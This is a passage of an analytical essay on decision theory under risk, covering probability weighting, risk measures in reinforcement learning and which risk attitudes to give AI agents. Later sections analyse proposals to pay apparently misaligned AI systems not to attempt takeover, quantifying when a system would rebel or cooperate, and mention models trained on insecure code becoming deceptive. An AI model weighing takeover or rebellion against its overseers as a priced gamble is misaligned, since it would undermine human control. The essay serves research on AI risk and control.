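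The best plan may have to include random choices. Jeantet gives an example with a weighting function that jumps from 0 to 0.45 as soon as the probability p is positive, and from 0.45 to 1 when p exceeds 0.7. A sure 5 is worth 5, and an even chance of 10 or 1 is worth 1 + 0.45 × 9 = 5.05. If the agent takes the gamble with probability 0.4 and the sure 5 otherwise, it has an 80% chance of at least 5, which gets a weight of 1, and a 20% chance of 10, which gets a weight of 0.45. The mixture is worth 1 + 4 + 0.45 × 5 = 7.25.

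With a jump at zero, there may be no best plan. Let X be a 70% chance of 100 and Y a 10% chance of 500, with nothing otherwise. The example agent values X at 64.5 and Y at 67.5. If it takes Y with a small probability ε and otherwise X, the mixture is worth 84.5 − 17ε, because any chance of Y makes the prize of 500 possible. The value rises as ε gets smaller, but drops back to 64.5 when ε is zero. Whether the draw selects X or Y, the agent would rather draw again, as the mother in Machina's example would if she forgot that she had already tossed the coin.

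The approximation by Brihaye and colleagues depends on their assumption that the weighting functions are continuous. If two plans differ only in whether a disaster has probability zero or one in a billion, their outcome distributions are almost the same, but the example agent may value them very differently.

*Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility* (Gilbert and Spanjaard, 2017) finds that random choices also make planning easier under skew-symmetric bilinear utility, another alternative to expected utility. Finding the best deterministic plan under this theory is NP-hard, but the best randomised plan can be found in polynomial time.

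### Applying the weights at every step

Another way to restore the shortcut is to change what the agent values. It can apply its weighting function at each chance event and pass the resulting number back to the previous stage, instead of weighting the final outcomes of the whole plan. B then counts as a prize of 98.6 after heads, so a half chance of B is worth 46.8, less than the 47.5 for a half chance of A. The agent prefers A both before and after the toss, so it carries out its plan and has no reason to pay the trader.

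*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) uses valuations with this recursive structure. It calls a valuation of costs over time *time consistent* if, whenever two plans cost the same now and one ranks at least as high from the next stage on, that plan also ranks at least as high now. It cites an earlier theorem showing that, under a few further conditions, every time-consistent valuation is built from one-step valuations in this way.

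The drawback of valuing a prospect step by step is that its value depends on how many steps the risk is divided into. Suppose the example agent will receive 100 after ten steps unless something goes wrong, which has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening at each step. The prospect is worth about 90 if valued as a whole, but only about 35 if valued step by step, because it loses a tenth of its value at each step. The agent would then prefer an even chance of 100 settled in one step, which is worth 47.5, even though the almost certain prize dominates it. The number of steps often depends just on the software, such as how many times a second a robot updates its position, and doubling that rate would make the agent more cautious about the same dangers.

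### Which measures work step by step

In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) study planning over a fixed number of steps, where rewards aren't discounted and the program knows only its current state and the time. They prove that the only summaries of the total reward that dynamic programming can optimise exactly in this setting are the average and the exponential-utility valuations. The exponential-utility valuations, which engineers call *entropic risk measures*, have the same form as the K(X) of the previous section.

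Exponential utility works because it is a form of expected utility in which past rewards don't affect how options rank. The utility of r + X is exp(sr) times the utility of X, so rewards already earned multiply every option's utility by the same factor. With other utility functions, the program has to keep track of the reward so far. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that a plan optimal for an entropic risk measure at the start can remain optimal at every later stage, which is generally not true of other risk measures.

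Backward induction can optimise the mean, the worst outcome or the best outcome separately, but not the example agent's weighted average of the three.

The most common risk measure in engineering is *conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, the average over a fixed worst share of outcomes. It is a rank-dependent rule without jumps. For the worst 10%, w stays at 0 until p reaches 0.9 and then rises in a straight line to 1. An agent that averages over the worst 60% values B at 105.4 and A at 100 after heads. Before the toss, it values a half chance of A at 16.7 and a half chance of B at 14.4, so backward induction selects the wrong plan here too.

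In this case a planner could correct the error by changing the share. Getting nothing on tails accounts for 50 of the 60 percentage points, so the remaining 10 cover the worst 20% of outcomes after heads. Averaged over its worst 20%, B is worth 86.3, and the planner rightly chooses A. Many algorithms for CVaR divide the share among branches in this way, but they can fail, as Godbout and Durand (2025) explain in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. The shares that an algorithm assigns while looking for a plan may be inconsistent with those needed to evaluate it, and the algorithm then returns a plan whose value it has miscalculated. Godbout and Durand also construct a process in which no single plan is best for every initial share.

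A planner can maximise CVaR another way. It picks a target z, divides the average shortfall below z by the share of worst outcomes that CVaR covers, and maximises z minus the result. For a fixed z, this is an expected-utility problem, so backward induction solves it if the program tracks the reward so far. The planner then repeats the calculation for different targets.

Recent work has filled some gaps in this theory. Many learning problems are discounted, meaning that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. For exponential utility in these problems, *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) found no earlier learning algorithm for small problems that was guaranteed to reach the best fixed policy. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) instead applies entropic risk at each step and studies how many samples learning requires. *Optimizing Return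 Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives examples of rules outside expected utility that a program can optimise over a fixed number of steps by working with whole distributions of reward. It leaves open whether this can be done for any such rule in discounted problems that never end.

### Learning with distorted probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, observes the rewards, and adjusts its policy to increase them. The probabilities are usually unknown, so it has to work from samples. To use a weighting function, it can run the same policy many times, sort the runs by total reward, and give each run a decision weight according to its rank. With 1,000 runs, the example agent gives the best run a weight of about 0.051 and the worst about 0.101, so these two runs get about 15% of the total weight. Each of the other runs gets 0.00085.

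Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, adapt a standard training method to weights of this kind. Using known utility and weighting functions, the program rescales the reward from each sampled run, counting each increment in proportion to the slope of w at the chance of exceeding that level. It then makes the actions that led to high rescaled rewards more likely. Lepel and Barakat prove that training approaches a policy that no small adjustment would noticeably improve, although a very different policy might be better. They also show that the policy needs only the current state, the time and the reward so far, not the whole history. Once trained, the program follows this policy throughout a run without recalculating partway through which policy is best.

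The method requires w to have a slope everywhere, which excludes jumps. If we applied it to the example agent anyway, it would multiply every reward by 0.85, the slope between the jumps, and the program would learn to maximise expected reward. Accounting for the jumps would not change this. The method uses policies that give every action some chance, however small, so they all have the same best and worst possible outcomes, and the extra weights on those outcomes cancel when policies are compared. Training can make a dangerous action rarer, but the jump at one would make a difference only if the action's probability reached zero, which it never does. A designer who wants that difference has to remove the action from the program's options.

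Lepel and Barakat leave open how to discover someone's weighting function. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first identifies an agent's preferred weighting function and then trains a policy to match it. It will be hard to identify a jump with such methods, for the same reason that it is hard in laboratory experiments.

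### Disasters missing from the data

Suppose each trial of a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of 1,000,000, and otherwise nothing happens. The chance of seeing no loss in 100,000 trials is 0.999999^100,000, or about 90%. The table shows how different rules value one more trial, using both the true probability and the frequency in the sample.

| Rule | True value | Estimate with no disaster (90% of samples) | Estimate with one disaster (9%) |
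|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | −1 | 0 | −10 |
| Average of the worst 1% | −100 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Prelec's weights, α = 0.65 | −126 | 0 | −562 |
| Example agent | −100,001 | 0 | −100,009 |

In nine samples out of ten, the example agent's estimate is wrong by b times the loss, or 100,000. Collecting more data doesn't reliably help. A clean record over 100,000 trials is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a disaster probability of up to about 3 in 100,000. The expected value is then between 0 and −30, and after a billion clean trials it would be between 0 and −0.003. But the example agent's value would still be either 0 or about −100,000, because no clean record, however long, shows that a disaster is impossible.

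Rules without jumps do better because a small change in probability can't change the value much. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) shows that if outcomes lie in a range of width D and the slope of the weighting function never exceeds L, an error of δ in the cumulative probabilities changes the value by at most D × L × δ. For the average of the worst 1%, L is 100. With D at 1,000,000 and δ at one in a million, the limit is 100, which equals the error in the second row. A weighting function with a jump has no finite L, so it has no such limit.

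*Matching Markets meet Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) makes a weaker assumption called Hölder continuity, under which a change of δ in probability changes the weight by at most a constant times some positive power of δ. This allows Tversky and Kahneman's function, which is infinitely steep at zero, but still excludes jumps. (It also excludes Prelec's function, which rises from zero faster than any power of p.)

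Continuity alone doesn't guarantee small errors. An agent with exponential utility and s = −1/100,000 would pay about 2,200 to avoid the one-in-a-million disaster. With s = −1/50,000, it would pay about 309,000, and its estimate would be wrong by that amount whenever its sample contained no disaster. Marthe and colleagues note that L can grow exponentially with the range of rewards under exponential utility, but depends only on the chosen share under CVaR.

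A program can leave out a rare disaster even when it is given the true probabilities. Many systems that learn whole distributions store each one as N equally likely points. With 1,000 points, each represents a probability of one in a thousand, so an outcome with probability one in a million disappears. Marthe and colleagues prove that after H steps the resulting error is at most L × H × R/(2N), where R is the range of total rewards. When they calculated CVaR for a 70-step process using 1,000 points, the error grew with the square of the number of steps, as predicted, but stayed well below this bound. With a jump in probability weighting, adding points doesn't solve the problem, because some possible disaster will always be too unlikely to be represented.

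### What designers use instead

A designer who wants extra caution about bad outcomes can spread the jump at one over a fixed share of the probability, such as the worst 1%. One such rule gives 90% of the weight to the average outcome and 10% to the average of the worst 1%. For a 1% chance of losing 1,000,000, it gives a value of −109,000, the same as a rule with b = 0.10 and no jump at zero. For a one-in-a-million chance of the same loss, the smoothed rule gives −10.9, while the rule with the jump gives about −100,001. The two rules treat fairly likely disasters the same way, but the extra weight from the smoothed rule shrinks as disasters become rarer. The slope of its weighting function never exceeds 10.9.

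The designer still has to choose how large the worst share should be. A smaller share puts more emphasis on extreme losses but leaves less data to estimate them from. In 100,000 runs, the worst 1% is 1,000 runs and the worst 0.01% is ten. CVaR used alone also leaves out everything outside the worst share, so it can give two policies the same score even when one does better in all the remaining cases. Keeping most of the weight on the average avoids this.

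Designers can also keep the jump and list the possible disasters using engineering knowledge instead of samples. The program then takes the worst outcome from the list and needs data only for the expected utility, which is easier to estimate. This solves the statistical problem, but how cautiously the program acts depends on which disasters the designers list.

A program can act cautiously without any special probability weighting, because a catastrophe that ends all future rewards is already a heavy penalty. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studies programs that maximise ordinary expected reward but can fall into a permanent catastrophic state. In 495 versions of the model, when conditions tended to improve, the best policy near the catastrophe was to play safe, even though the risky action had the higher immediate expected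 value. When conditions tended to get worse, the best policy there was to gamble, even though the safe action had the lower expected loss, because a program likely to decline anyway has little to lose. A designer may welcome the caution but not the gambling.

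## Which risk attitudes to give AI agents

A program that manages investments or books travel has some attitude to risk, whether or not anyone chose it. Its designers could have it maximise expected utility, weight outcomes by rank, or copy the attitude of the person it works for. According to one well-known argument, they have little choice, because any sufficiently capable AI system will end up maximising expected utility.

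### Whether exploitation forces expected utility

Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave early versions of this argument. Its first premise is that an agent that violates any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms is open to a money pump. Developers and market competition push AI systems towards competence, and a competent system doesn't waste its resources. Advanced systems will therefore satisfy the axioms, and so behave as if they were maximising expected utility.

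The claim about money pumps is too strong for the continuity axiom, since Gustafsson's pump for that axiom makes a loss almost certain but doesn't guarantee it. One could reply that capable systems will avoid almost certain losses too. But a system that accepts such losses because it regards some outcome as infinitely bad, such as the suffering of infinitely many people, might still be hard to exploit. A stranger who demands £100 to prevent infinite suffering would have to persuade it that no other use of the money would do more to prevent such suffering.

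Competition probably does not remove every weakness of this kind either. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and a third Z, X, Y, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards have kept majority voting in very competitive markets, presumably because hardly anyone can exploit the circular preferences. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences and be able to supply whatever the trades require. Someone who can do both can often cheat the agent more simply, with false information or threats, which also work on expected-utility maximisers.

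Making a system satisfy the axioms also takes effort that developers could use to improve it in other ways, and maximising expected utility exactly takes too much computation in a complicated world. Even a system that designs its own successor might not want to repair its preferences. If it has circular preferences and prefers Z to X, it won't want a successor that pays to get X instead of Z.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would support very few predictions unless the utility function were restricted. Gustafsson's academic, who paid for three swaps and ended up with his original contract, maximises expected utility if he values each contract differently at different times. An agent's utility function can also depend on its own actions. For example, it might value profitable trades only if they are legal. A chess program that considers only legal moves can beat any human without having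 any goals outside the game.

A weaker and more plausible conclusion is that competition pushes AI systems towards satisfying the axioms in situations where violating them often leads to large losses.

### Who could exploit a rank-dependent system

A rank-dependent system's preferences are already complete, transitive and consistent with dominance, so this pressure applies only to its violations of independence and continuity. A trader can charge the example agent a fee of 3 for cancelling a free exchange only if the trader knows what the agent will choose after the coin lands and reaches the agent before the toss.

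Exploiting a person's probability weighting is hard, but exploiting a commercial AI agent's is easier. An attacker can open an account, put the same offers to one copy of the agent thousands of times, work out its probability weights, and then use the most effective offers on every other copy. Jumps in the weighting make exploitation even easier, because threatening the agent with a very unlikely disaster may be enough.

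Keeping to a plan protects an agent against money pumps that exploit violations of independence, and an AI agent that stores its plan may be better at keeping to it than a person. But it must make the plan before the first offer arrives and remember it. An agent that starts each session with no memory can't carry a plan from one session to the next, and a developer who retrains an agent partway through a series of offers may replace it with one that has different plans.

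If an agent keeps to its plans, the exploitation argument is much stronger against jumps in its weighting function than against a curved weighting function, because keeping to plans doesn't stop an agent with jumps from overpaying in a single purchase.

### Paying AI systems not to rebel

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to be risk-averse, but through their utility function. The main purpose is to protect against *misaligned* systems, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Such a system may have nothing to lose by trying to take control from humans. Developers could give it something to lose by paying it to cooperate and letting it spend the money, within limits, on its own goals.

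This would be hopelessly expensive for a system that values resources in proportion to their amount. If it thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success, even a fully trusted offer would have to exceed half the universe. Forethought therefore proposes *constant absolute risk aversion*, or CARA, which means maximising the expected value of

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where w is the agent's wealth, including the present value of its future payments, and α measures its caution. Utility rises with wealth but never reaches 1.

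Suppose w is in dollars, α = 0.01, and the agent thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success and humans have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it x dollars. It gets nothing if the takeover fails or humans break their promise. A takeover has an expected utility of at most 0.5, so cooperation is better if 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) exceeds 0.5, and $394 is enough. At a discount rate of 10% a year, this comes to about 10 cents a day. Forethought suggests paying far more, both to leave a margin for error and because the systems may have moral claims of their own.

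The system cooperates only if it thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover, so the scheme doesn't restrain a system that is almost sure its takeover would succeed. An agent that is too cautious may also prefer a small, likely theft to cooperation. If it could either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, it would steal whenever α was above about 0.072. But α can be much smaller than 0.01. At one in a million, the agent is nearly risk-neutral about bets of $1,000, and its price for cooperation is about $3.94 million, which might be affordable if the system is very productive.

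### Weights or utility

Forethought gives several reasons for preferring CARA to rank-dependent utility and other kinds of risk aversion. One is that CARA utility is bounded above, so no prize, however large, can outweigh everything else. This is a reason to bound utility, but a rank-dependent agent can have the same bounded utility function. The table shows the payment needed to prevent a takeover attempt if the agent thinks it has a 51% chance of being paid.

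| Agent | Takeover has a 50% chance | Takeover has a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 98.0% of the universe | 0.0002% of the universe |
| Example agent, utility equal to money | 98.2% of the universe | 10.3% of the universe |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | $393 | $0.0002 |
| Example agent's weights with CARA utility | $404 | $10.92 |

The jump at one doesn't help, because the agent may end up with nothing whether it rebels or cooperates. The jump at zero does harm, because when utility equals money, it makes even a rebellion with almost no chance of success worth a twentieth of the universe to the agent. Bounding utility removes most of this danger, and the jumps then add only about $11 to the price in both columns.

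Forethought's next reason is that an agent with CARA doesn't take more risks as it gets richer. This too comes from the exponential utility function, which makes the ranking of options independent of past gains. Any rank-dependent agent with this utility function also accepts the same bets at every level of wealth.

CARA preferences are also unaffected by random background risks. Forethought's claim that only CARA and risk-neutral agents have this property is true among expected-utility maximisers, but Mu and colleagues' theorem shows that agents with neo-additive weighting and utility equal to money also have it, as long as the risks are bounded. An agent that combines jumps with CARA utility does not have the property, because background risk changes how much the extra weights matter compared with the average.

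Independence from background risk makes training easier, because trainers can tell which choice is correct without knowing what else the AI owns or expects. They can offer it lotteries with real prizes and reward choices that follow the desired rule. This could teach a rank-dependent rule too, but a jump at one would be harder to teach. If the AI suspects that a promised sure payment may not arrive, it won't treat the payment as certain, and the jump gives it no reason to prefer that option.

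Forethought's other training method favours expected utility more clearly. In *payment-augmented reinforcement learning*, the AI earns money as it earns reward, and trainers choose the payments so that each unit of reward adds the same amount to the utility of the AI's wealth. If α = 0.01 and each unit adds 0.1, then without discounting the AI receives $10.54 for the first unit of reward and $69.31 for the ninth. A policy with the highest average reward then has the highest expected utility too. No payment schedule can teach probability weighting in this way, because average reward always weights each result in proportion to its probability.

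Finally, CARA satisfies the axioms, so an agent with CARA preferences won't discover on reflection that a trader can money-pump it. This argument does count against every rank-dependent rule with a nonlinear w, at least if the agent can't keep to its plans. Forethought concedes that real systems could only approximate CARA and might still be exploitable, but replies that no change of preferences would fix a weakness caused by limited computing power.

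### How cautious each rule is about catastrophes

CARA utility has an upper bound but no lower one, and the disutility of a loss grows exponentially with its size. Forethought illustrates this with an AI that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. With α = 0.01, it would refuse a nearly certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. The next table shows the smallest nearly certain gain for which each agent would accept a one-in-100-million chance of various losses.

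| Possible loss | Expected value | Example agent | CARA, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.000005 | 56 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 111 | 0.02 |
| 1,500 | 0.000015 | 167 | 3.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.00002 | 222 | No gain is enough |

The amount an agent with CARA would give up to avoid a given loss approaches zero as the loss becomes less likely. But at any fixed probability, some losses are so large that no gain could compensate for the risk. The amount the example agent would give up grows only in proportion to the loss, but hardly falls as the loss becomes less likely. CARA therefore avoids the jump's effect of making an agent give up a nearly fixed amount to avoid a given loss, however unlikely, but it still allows extreme caution about catastrophes.

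Forethought argues that this caution usually doesn't give an AI a reason to take over to prevent catastrophes itself. Suppose that 2,000 red paperclips would be a catastrophe for the AI, and that there is a 20% chance of this happening unless the AI successfully takes over. If it rebels, with a 50% chance of success, the chance of catastrophe falls to 10%. If it cooperates, the chance stays at 20%, but the AI has a 51% chance of receiving $394, which it can use to make 394 blue paperclips. With exponential utility, having these blue paperclips in a catastrophe removes about 98% of the loss in utility. The chance of a catastrophe without them is 9.8%, slightly less than the 10% after rebellion, so the AI cooperates.

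The argument assumes that the AI will still receive its payment in a catastrophe and be able to use it. This assumption also limits how far the AI can be trusted to follow instructions that increase the risk of catastrophe. Forethought estimates that an AI that is 50% sure it could receive and spend its payment in a catastrophe will accept a doubling of the risk, and one that is 90% sure will accept a tenfold increase. A thousandfold increase requires 99.9% confidence. If the chance of a catastrophe starts at one in a billion, an ordinary instruction could easily increase it a thousandfold.

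An agent whose probability weighting jumps at one refuses different risks. The example agent would accept about 0.85 to let an existing risk of losing 1,000,000 rise from one in a billion to one in a million. It would demand a high price only if the loss had previously been impossible.

Forethought warns that an AI that has CARA and cares only about human welfare might try to cause human extinction to rule out a tiny risk of something worse. As with Pettigrew's donor, the danger comes from combining risk aversion with the aim of maximising total welfare, and Forethought advises companies not to do this. It thinks CARA is better suited to systems that follow instructions within fixed rules. For these systems, a catastrophe would be an outcome in which they had seriously broken the rules.

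### Long runs and many copies

Another worry is that a cautious AI might reason its way out of its caution. Johanna Thoma, Hayden Wilkinson, H. Orri Stefánsson and others have discussed arguments of this kind. Someone who turns down a single favourable bet may accept 1,000 independent bets of the same kind, because the gains and losses largely even out. If they expect to face the choice 1,000 times, they seem to have a reason to accept every time. These arguments don't affect CARA, which Forethought counts as an advantage.

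The table shows results for several rules applied to a bet with an even chance of gaining 110 or losing 100. Each entry is the sure amount that the agent considers as good as the whole set of bets. Utility equals money except in the last row.

| Rule | One bet | 1,000 bets | 10,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 5 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| w(p) = p² | −47.5 | about 3,130 | about 44,100 |
| Example agent | −0.25 | −250 | −2,500 |
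| CARA, α = 0.01 | −42.2 | −42,200 | −422,000 |

The agent with weighting function p² refuses one bet but accepts any set of more than about 140, because the expected gain grows in proportion to the number of bets while the typical spread grows only with its square root. When utility equals money, an agent with any weighting function that is continuous at zero and one also accepts a large enough set, because the value per bet approaches the expected value as the number of bets increases.

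The best and worst possible totals, however, grow as fast as the expected gain, so repetition doesn't reduce the influence of a jump. If w has both a curve and jumps, the effect of the curve fades as bets are repeated, but the effect of the jumps remains. The long-run argument is therefore no more effective against the example agent than against an agent with CARA, and this part of Forethought's case doesn't count against neo-additive weighting with utility equal to money.

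It is debatable whether immunity is a virtue. The chance of losing money overall on 10,000 of these bets is about one in a million, and an investment program that turned them down would probably annoy its owner. Lowering α below about 0.0009 makes the CARA agent accept them, but it then accepts a single bet too. The example agent refuses only because the worst possible total gets steadily worse as bets are added. If bankruptcy law caps its losses at 10,000, it accepts any set of 103 or more bets.

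The argument from many copies is about many instances of the same AI that each face the bet once, rather than one AI that faces it many times. If every copy cares about the total and reasons in the same way, each can treat its choice as a choice for all of them. With w(p) = p², 1,000 copies reasoning this way would accept a bet that a single copy would refuse on its own.

A copy with w(p) = p² that treats the others' choices as already settled refuses the bet if all the others refuse, but accepts once about 35 others have accepted, because their bets give it enough background risk. The copies can therefore settle into all refusing or all accepting, so the same AI might be cautious in one deployment and nearly risk-neutral in another. The example agent's choice doesn't depend on the other copies.

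All this assumes that copies care about one another's winnings. Forethought leaves open whether they would, and suggests paying every instance so that the scheme works either way. The argument also applies much better to investments than to takeovers, because one failed takeover attempt may end every later opportunity. The attempts therefore aren't independent bets whose results average out.

### Matching the user's attitude

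Forethought is mainly concerned with what an AI wants for itself. An AI assistant also takes risks with other people's money and time, so whose attitude to risk should it follow? In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) imagine two people, Nate and Kate, planning a dinner. Both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, but they have only a 50% chance of getting into the fashionable one, and the mediocre one takes reservations. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, while Kate books a table at the mediocre one. To serve both of them well, an assistant would need to know their attitudes to risk as well as their tastes and the probabilities.

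Developers could make an AI assistant a *proxy* that copies its user's attitude to risk, or they could offer *off-the-shelf tools* whose attitudes they set or tightly limit. The case for proxies is strongest if people value their way of handling risk for its own sake. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's retirement savings and wins slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. The client has lost nothing if she values caution only as a means to having money, but the adviser has wronged her if she also cares about not taking such risks.

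Clatterbuck and her co-authors prefer to represent attitudes to risk separately from utility, as rank-dependent theories do. One of their reasons is the Allais choices. They also compare Kate with Tate, who doesn't mind risk but dislikes the fashionable restaurant's food. A single utility function could give them both the same numbers and predict the same booking. But if the fashionable restaurant started taking reservations, only Kate would go there.

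But a jump at one would represent Kate badly. Suppose dinner at the fashionable restaurant is worth 2.05 times as much to her as dinner at the mediocre one, and going without dinner is worth zero. With the example agent's weights, a 50% chance of the better dinner is worth 0.974 of the mediocre one, so she books the mediocre restaurant. If she then learns that it loses one booking in a million, the value of her booking falls to 0.90 of a certain mediocre dinner, and she takes the 50% chance instead. Hardly anyone would change plans over so small a risk. A continuous curve that gave a 50% chance a weight of 0.475 would describe her better.

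Clatterbuck and colleagues don't recommend building any formal theory into a proxy. They read the evidence as showing that no theory describes everyone, and that the same person may fit different theories in different situations. They also find that people's choices between hypothetical lotteries predict their behaviour poorly. People's general descriptions of their willingness to take risks are more reliable, but too coarse to determine the shape of a weighting function. An assistant that tried to learn w from a few dozen lottery questions would probably learn the quirks of the questions.

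They therefore lean towards tools, offered as a menu like the one investment firms give savers. In a hypothetical comparison by the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grew to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one, with maximum losses of 14% and 44%. A saver can use these figures to choose a portfolio without knowing any decision theory. Limiting the menu also keeps developers from supplying reckless agents, for which they may share the blame. Users have no claim to such agents, just as a driver who likes to weave through traffic at high speed has no claim to a self-driving car that does the same.

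This proposal conflicts with Forethought's less than it seems to, because an AI can be cautious about its own payments and still follow someone else's attitude to risk when managing their affairs. Forethought compares such an AI to a hedge-fund trader who is careful with his own money but whose bonus encourages him to take risks with the fund's. It suggests that the right payments could give the AI any attitude to risk with the user's wealth.

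That is too broad if the payments depend only on results. An agent that maximises the expected utility of its pay satisfies independence when it chooses between gambles for its user, whatever bonus each result earns, so it can't reproduce Kate's choices if they violate independence. Her assistant would have to be paid for choosing the option that her rule ranks highest, and someone would have to check those choices.

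### Whether trained caution carries over

Training a language model to make cautious choices seems fairly easy. Forethought cites a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 32 examples, after which it chose cautiously between gambles and described itself as risk-averse. It is less clear what else such training changes. In other work, the same researchers found that training models to write insecure code made them deceptive and hostile in unrelated conversations. Forethought thinks training in caution might similarly make a model timid or unambitious in general, and recommends testing for this.

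The scheme also requires caution learned from small gambles to persist when the prize is enormous, since nobody can safely offer a model a real chance to take over the world. Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. In 2026 Kristina Zhang and colleagues tested several training methods on language models. According to Forethought's summary, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. The results are encouraging but far from decisive, because the high-stakes questions can't reproduce a real opportunity to take over.

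The kind of caution a model has learned also matters. Take an agent with CARA and α = 0.01, and another with utility equal to money and probability weighting that jumps by 0.25 at one but not at zero. Both prefer a sure $40 to an even chance of $100, and both still choose the sure option if the two prizes are a million times larger. But offered a 90% chance of $40 or a 45% chance of $100, the agent with CARA still takes the smaller prize, while the agent with the jump switches to the larger one. The agent with the jump would also take a 50% chance of the universe over a 51% chance of $394. Tests of trained caution therefore need questions in which no option is certain and the risky prize grows while the safer one stays the same.
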